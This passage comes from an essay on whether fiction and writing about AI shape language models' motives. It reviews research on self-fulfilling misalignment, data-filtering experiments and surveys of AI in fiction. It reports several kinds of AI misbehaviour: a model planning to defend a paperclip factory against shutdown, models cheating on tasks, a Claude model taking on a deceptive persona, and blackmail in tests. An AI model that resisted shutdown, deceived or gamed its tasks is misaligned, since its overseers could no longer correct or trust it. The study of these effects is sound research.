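This result comes closest to showing HAL's influence on a real model, but it doesn't quite fit the theory about evil AIs. In this passage HAL is lonely and isn't resisting anything, and a little later he hears the truth and carries on with the launch. The passage about the man in the desert suggests that a model could learn to value survival from stories about people. A reader of one essay that cited the HAL passage complained that the essay left out the man, and concluded that models would understand self-preservation without any fictional AIs.

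Copying is clearer in an example about paperclips. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the same work, Grosse (2023) described asking the model to think like a superintelligent agent and plan how to make a large number of paperclips. The model proposed gathering resources, building a huge automated factory and defending it against anyone who tried to shut it down. The most influential passages were mostly articles about the dangers of AI, and many of them discussed the paperclip maximizer by name. When the researchers asked about staplers instead, the model gave no such plan. An agent making staplers would have the same reason to defend its factory, so the model can't have worked the plan out from the goal alone and was evidently drawing on what it had read about paperclips.

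The method has serious limits. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text, and they studied only the effects of pretraining. They also found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so deleting a chapter by Clarke would probably not have changed the model's answer about being shut down.

### Turner's self-fulfilling prophecy

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, generalized these worries in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). Turner proposed that a model trained to predict essays about how powerful AIs will have bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because the essays would help bring about what they warned of.

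According to Transformer, Turner has noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. This is part of the case that the predictions taught the models what to do. But the predictions may simply have been right, or researchers may find only the kinds of misbehaviour they already look for.

Some small experiments show that the last of these is possible. Researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In a study by Anthropic, a model trained on invented reports of Claude cheating on its tasks became more likely to cheat.

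It has also happened by accident. While Anthropic was training the Claude 4 models, one of them sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, and Anthropic had to train that behavior out. Safety researchers, not science fiction writers, had written the harmful text. It described how a Claude model had behaved in an experiment, which probably made the character more convincing for Claude to play than HAL or Skynet.

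After a reader asked Turner to make clear that people should be able to discuss openly how AIs might go wrong, he added a note that developers should change how they train AI and leave human conversation alone. Developers could filter out the worst text, label it so that the model learns to treat it separately, or add more text about AIs that behave well. Turner told Transformer that the whole idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

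### Models that had read almost nothing about AI

Tice and colleagues tested this idea by comparing four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that had read different things about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most of the text about AI, including anything unfriendly about characters like HAL, and the researchers replaced the filtered documents, about 9 per cent of the total, with other text. The last two learned from the ordinary text plus many invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs in these documents behave badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

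The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model, addressing it as an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. The invented documents covered some of these situations but not others.

| What the model read | Bad choices in situations that the invented documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
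| Web text with most of the AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for behaving well, choosing the bad action somewhat less often than the 50% expected by chance. The preference became stronger when the researchers removed discussion of AI from the training text. This is the best evidence so far that such discussion does harm.

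But the filter removed news, essays and research along with the fiction, so the experiment can't show whether science fiction did more harm than research on AI safety. Science fiction can't be the only cause, since a model trained on almost nothing about AI still chose badly in up to 31 per cent of cases. The filtered model also did worse than the ordinary one on questions about traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was close to guessing.

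Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. One likely reason is that the AIs in the good documents often consider doing wrong and decide against it, so the model reads about temptation and refusal together. The filtered model was more like Frankenstein's creature, who couldn't imagine how one man could murder another and soon lost that innocence when he heard Volney's history.

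The good documents kept closely to what an AI does in a crisis. They took many forms, including news articles, lectures and film plots, but most were not stories. Fiction alone did much worse. One fiction set consisted of old novels with a kind AI added, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from Huck's raft trip to a decision about its own shutdown.

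This seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that stories helped, but the two findings may not conflict much. Claude is a much more capable model than these models, and Anthropic's stories explain at length why the AI does what it does. Perhaps the explanations help and the storytelling adds little, which would also fit the success of the conversations about ethical advice.

### What later training can undo

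The AI Futures Project, whose own scenario *AI 2027* describes AIs that deceive their makers, doubts that such writing makes much difference, arguing that the later stages of training outweigh pretraining. Claude, for example, has read about the Terminator but behaves mostly like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which few writers on the internet and hardly any fictional robots have. In the study that used invented reports of cheating, quite simple training afterwards removed most of the effect. The group also expects practice on hard problems to teach future models to seek success and power, whatever they have read.

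Tice and colleagues' results support this only in part. They gave all four models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The effect of good examples lasted, since the model trained on documents about good AIs then chose badly 9 per cent of the time in the situations the documents covered, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training can more easily correct a fault that the model already shows clearly. Bad documents did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them only towards the end of pretraining. The further training was much simpler than what large companies use, so it may have left more of the earlier effects in place.

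Later training also doesn't always carry over to new situations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. If training often leaves such gaps, what a model has read will matter more than the AI Futures Project thinks.

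In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Ed Finn (2026) says people have told their machines thousands of frightening stories about AI, and he wants them to write better ones for models to read. The AI Futures Project agrees that the influence of stories on models could be useful, since a model that behaves like the AIs in bad stories should also behave like those in good ones, and developers can produce as many good stories as they like.

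Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2026) is more sceptical about the stories themselves. Gefter thinks tales of AIs acquiring a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Her first example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told a television audience that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a human worker to solve a puzzle for it and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and cites the transcripts of the experiment. Harari has repeated it on another programme and in the *New York Times*, so it is probably now in the training data of many language models.

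## What surveys of hundreds of works show

Almost every discussion of fictional AI mentions HAL and Skynet, but famous machines may not be typical. Since 2018, several researchers have surveyed larger collections, ranging from about a hundred films and series to more than eight hundred works. They studied what stories teach people about AI, what people hope and fear, or how well fictional machines make decisions. None set out to count where the machines' motives come from, though two of the surveys contain some evidence.

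### Noessel's 35 lessons

For *Untold AI* (2018), the designer Christopher Noessel listed 119 films, series and television episodes with AI in them, from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) onwards. He asked what each one implied people should do about AI now, and drew 35 lessons from them. He then compared these lessons with the concerns in books and manifestos about the future of AI.

Noessel argues that audiences can reasonably take a fictional machine as typical of its kind unless something in the story shows that it isn't. He is answering an objection he imagines from D. F. Jones, who might protest that he never called all supercomputers fascist, just Colossus.

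The most common lesson in Noessel's ranking is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the lessons that evil people will use AI for evil ends and that AI will try to subjugate humanity. The lesson that AI will try to eliminate humans ranks fourteenth. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) says that most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which a machine becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity, but it gives no count. Noessel's ranking suggests that stories more often show machines trying to rule humanity than to destroy it.

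A few of his lessons hint at where a machine's motives come from.

| Noessel's lesson | Rank out of 35 | Nearest source of motive |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be evil | 7 | None |
| AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions | 10 | None, or physical change |
| AI will need human help to learn | 11 | Learned behaviour |
| Copying human minds will have unintended effects | 21 | Imitation |
| AI will pursue its goals unreasonably | 23 | Design |
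| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | Design |

These matches are loose. None of the 35 lessons is about damage or tampering, but the tenth probably includes some cases. Noessel mocks the idea that spilling champagne on a keyboard could make a computer take an interest in its owner's love life, which is roughly what happens in *Electric Dreams* (1984). That counts as a physical change under the definition used here.

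Noessel found no counterpart in the books and manifestos for eleven of the lessons, including that AI will be evil, that it will spontaneously develop emotions, and that it will want to become human. He thinks writers often give machines such goals because the plot needs them. Noessel says AI was "a new costume for the same old bad guys", especially between 1965 and 1985. He thinks writers since then have usually given a reason for the evil, except in the *Terminator* films.

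The change was probably less sharp than that, since *Colossus* and the first *Terminator* both date from the earlier period and give their computers at least a partial reason for going wrong.

Noessel dislikes one hopeful lesson even more, the idea that a machine will learn to value life by watching people. He expects developers to program good goals from the start. That was easier to assume in 2018, before language models showed how much of a machine's behavior could come from training on human writing.

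Noessel did the tagging himself and calls it debatable. He counts all of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* as one title but counts five *Terminator* films separately. The *Terminator*, *Star Wars*, *Transformers*, *Resident Evil* and *RoboCop* films make up 24 of his 119 titles. Only about seven titles come from outside English-language film and television.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works, including books and films, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes for these machines, each paired with a fear.

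| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more like machines |
| Ease: machines do the work that nobody wants to do | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines satisfy people's desires, for example as perfect friends | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: that power turns on the people who wanted it |

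Skynet, AM and Čapek's robots all belong under uprising, although they have quite different motives. Williamson's humanoids fit better under obsolescence, since they never turn against anyone. The pairs describe what happens to people, so readers can learn little from a machine's place in the table about why it acts as it does.

In the summary of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal suggests that the hopes turn into fears because people want machines to do things that require humanlike qualities, and those qualities would also let the machines refuse. Domin makes a similar point in *R.U.R.* when he says that nobody can hate man as much as man. The argument is stronger for a perfect friend, which may well need preferences of its own, than for a machine that washes dishes, which doesn't need them.

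Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and found that 55 per cent had heard of the idea of obsolescence and 44 per cent of the idea of uprising. The questionnaire described uprising only as computers becoming "more powerful than us", so some of the 44 per cent may not have been thinking of a revolt.

When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), about a robot boy who wants a mother's love, two named *The Terminator*, and nobody named *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The question favored Spielberg's film because it contained the film's title.

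### Six works behind one percentage

SciFi-Benchmark is the biggest of these collections. To build it, Sermanet and colleagues asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot made a good or bad decision. The model listed 824, including 95 science books. For each work, it recalled the important decisions, described what the machine did, and invented better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

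The study's best-known result is that only 21.2 per cent of the fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement. Random choices would have matched about 52 per cent of the time, so the machines apparently did much worse than chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a current model at the time, scored 79.4 per cent, or up to 95.8 per cent when given a written set of principles to follow.

But the 21.2 per cent comes from six works, not 824. Three people judged the answers to 51 questions drawn from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction. Sermanet and colleagues then dropped the answers on which the three disagreed. If each question supplied at most one fictional decision, 7 out of 33 decisions must have matched to give 21.2 per cent. One more match would have raised the figure to 24 per cent. In three of the six works, machines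 kill people, which is largely why the works are famous. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the percentage about how fictional machines usually behave.

The model's memory of the stories is also unreliable. Besides giving the wrong reason for Skynet's attack, it listed Ursula K. Le Guin's fantasy novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* and the vampire comedy *What We Do in the Shadows*, neither of which is about robots. Sermanet and colleagues reply that a test of ethics doesn't need accurate plots, because an invented dilemma can be just as hard. That is a fair defence of the test, but the errors still matter to anyone who wants to learn about the stories.

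The study also comes closest to a count of motives. A language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common was misinterpreting directives, at 14.8 per cent, followed by utilitarian calculation (harming some people for a greater good) at 14.6 per cent and conflicting goals at 11.9 per cent. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent.

Misread directives and conflicting goals both belong under design, so design would explain at least a quarter of the bad decisions. But Noessel ranked surprising interpretations of instructions only twenty-sixth. Both results could be right, since he counted lessons in films and series while the model counted moments in all kinds of works. The model may also have been biased towards an explanation that is common in writing about AI safety.

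The tags don't distinguish what a machine wants from how it came to want it. Self-preservation, for example, could come from design, as in Asimov's Third Law, or from imitation, as in M-5. A tagger relying on the model's mistaken account of Skynet would also probably choose utilitarian calculation instead of self-preservation.

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that fiction's most common explanation, that the AI misunderstands its instructions, is unrealistic because current models understand instructions well. They doubt that an AI capable of taking over the economy would misunderstand an order to make paperclips. But the dangerous AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe also understands its orders, and testing whether a model can pick out the good answer doesn't show whether it cares about what is good.

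### How to count the four explanations

Other surveys classify the machines differently. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues chose 115 artificial minds with the help of Japanese science fiction critics and writers. They compared nine characteristics and found four types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. A machine of any type could get its motives from any of the four sources. *Classification Schemas* groups Colossus, VIKI and Williamson's humanoids together because they share the goal of ending conflict, but they didn't necessarily acquire it in the same way.

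None of these categories matches the four sources of motive, so the relative frequency of the four explanations is unknown. Measuring it would be slow but not especially difficult. Researchers could take a random sample from a large catalogue of science fiction in several languages, so that fame played no part in the choice. They would then read or watch each work, pick its most important artificial mind, and answer five questions:

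1. What does the mind want at the beginning?
2. Does that change, or do only its powers, beliefs or circumstances change?
3. Does the story explain the motive by physical change, design, learned behaviour, imitation or nothing at all?
4. Who gives the explanation, and does the rest of the story support it?
5. Whom does the story blame?

The third question has to allow several answers for a single work, because most of them would apply to *R.U.R.* Adaptations need separate entries, since Clarke's novel explains HAL's breakdown and Kubrick's film doesn't.

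Two people should code every work without seeing each other's answers. If they agree on 80 works out of 100, and would have agreed on 30 by chance, they have agreed on 50 of the other 70, or 71 per cent. Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. A low kappa might mean that many stories are as unclear about motives as "Moxon's Master". If an explanation appeared in a quarter of 400 works, the margin of error on that share would be about four percentage points.

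### Astro Boy and Lem's robots

Noessel's list doesn't include Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, which began in Japan in 1952. Dr Tenma, a scientist, builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, then rejects him because he will never grow, and sells him to a circus. Victor Frankenstein treated his creature in much the same way, but Astro Boy doesn't take revenge. A kinder scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, takes him in, and he spends most of the series protecting people. He may have learned his goodness from Ochanomizu, or it may come from his design, since he was built with the power to tell good people from bad. Other robots in the series do harm because their owners want them to. In "The Greatest Robot on Earth" (1964–65), a robot called Pluto has no grudge against the seven strongest robots in the world, but he sets out to destroy them because his owner, a sultan, wants to possess the most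 powerful one.

Stanisław Lem, who wrote in Polish, gave his machines stranger motives. In *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl builds a huge thinking machine that insists two and two make seven and chases him when he won't agree. Bad workmanship explains the wrong answer but not why the machine gets angry. In the television play *The Faithful Robot* (1961), a robot servant wants to create a perfect human, so he makes a copy of his master and eventually poisons them both. The computer in *Golem XIV* (1981), like Colossus and AM, is meant to help its makers win wars, but it stops because it finds war illogical and prefers to lecture them on philosophy. Lem attributes this to its great intelligence but doesn't explain why intelligence would lead to those preferences, just as stories where a computer becomes conscious and hates people don't explain the hatred.

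English-language fiction has similar machines. Chiang's digients don't take revenge for neglect either, and the AIs in the film *Her* (2013) leave people behind without hurting them. Two writers can't show what is typical of Japanese or Polish fiction, but their work is a good reason not to treat percentages from mostly English-language lists as facts about the whole genre.

### Executives as villains

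In autumn 2026, American reporters noticed a run of films about sinister technology executives. *Silicon Valley's horror shows* (Pandey, 2026) lists four. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* is a drama about Mark Zuckerberg, and Alex Gibney's *Musk* is a four-hour documentary. *You Can See Everything*, also a documentary, follows Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, before she went to prison. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, due on Christmas Day, stars Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman, head of OpenAI.

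Pandey quotes a description of Garfield's Altman as a "manipulative, power-hungry psychopath". *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026) reports that the real Altman has seen the trailer and thinks it "looks like an awful movie". Earlier films such as *Jobs* had celebrated founders, but the historian Margaret O'Mara told Pandey that the public had since fallen out of love with the tech industry. *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) suggests that the new films could harm the industry's plans for AI or backfire on Hollywood.

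Four films are weak evidence that blame is moving from machines to their owners. Only *Artificial* is mainly about AI, and two are documentaries about real people. Killer machines haven't gone away either. In *Cineplexity*, a public radio discussion of films about them, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) say that killer machines feel more real than ever.

Blaming wicked owners is also an old idea. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, points to the billionaire in *Ex Machina* (2014), who experiments on machines and people. Twenty years earlier, Diego had SHODAN's ethics removed. Noessel's ranking already put evil people using AI five places above AI that is itself evil.

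Hermann, who wanted the public to worry less about rebellious machines and more about companies, would probably welcome a shift of blame from machines to their owners. Writers would also have less to explain, because a machine that does what a bad owner wants needs no motive of its own. For example, the studio releasing *Artificial* describes it as a battle over who should control AI, a plot that works even if the AI wants nothing.
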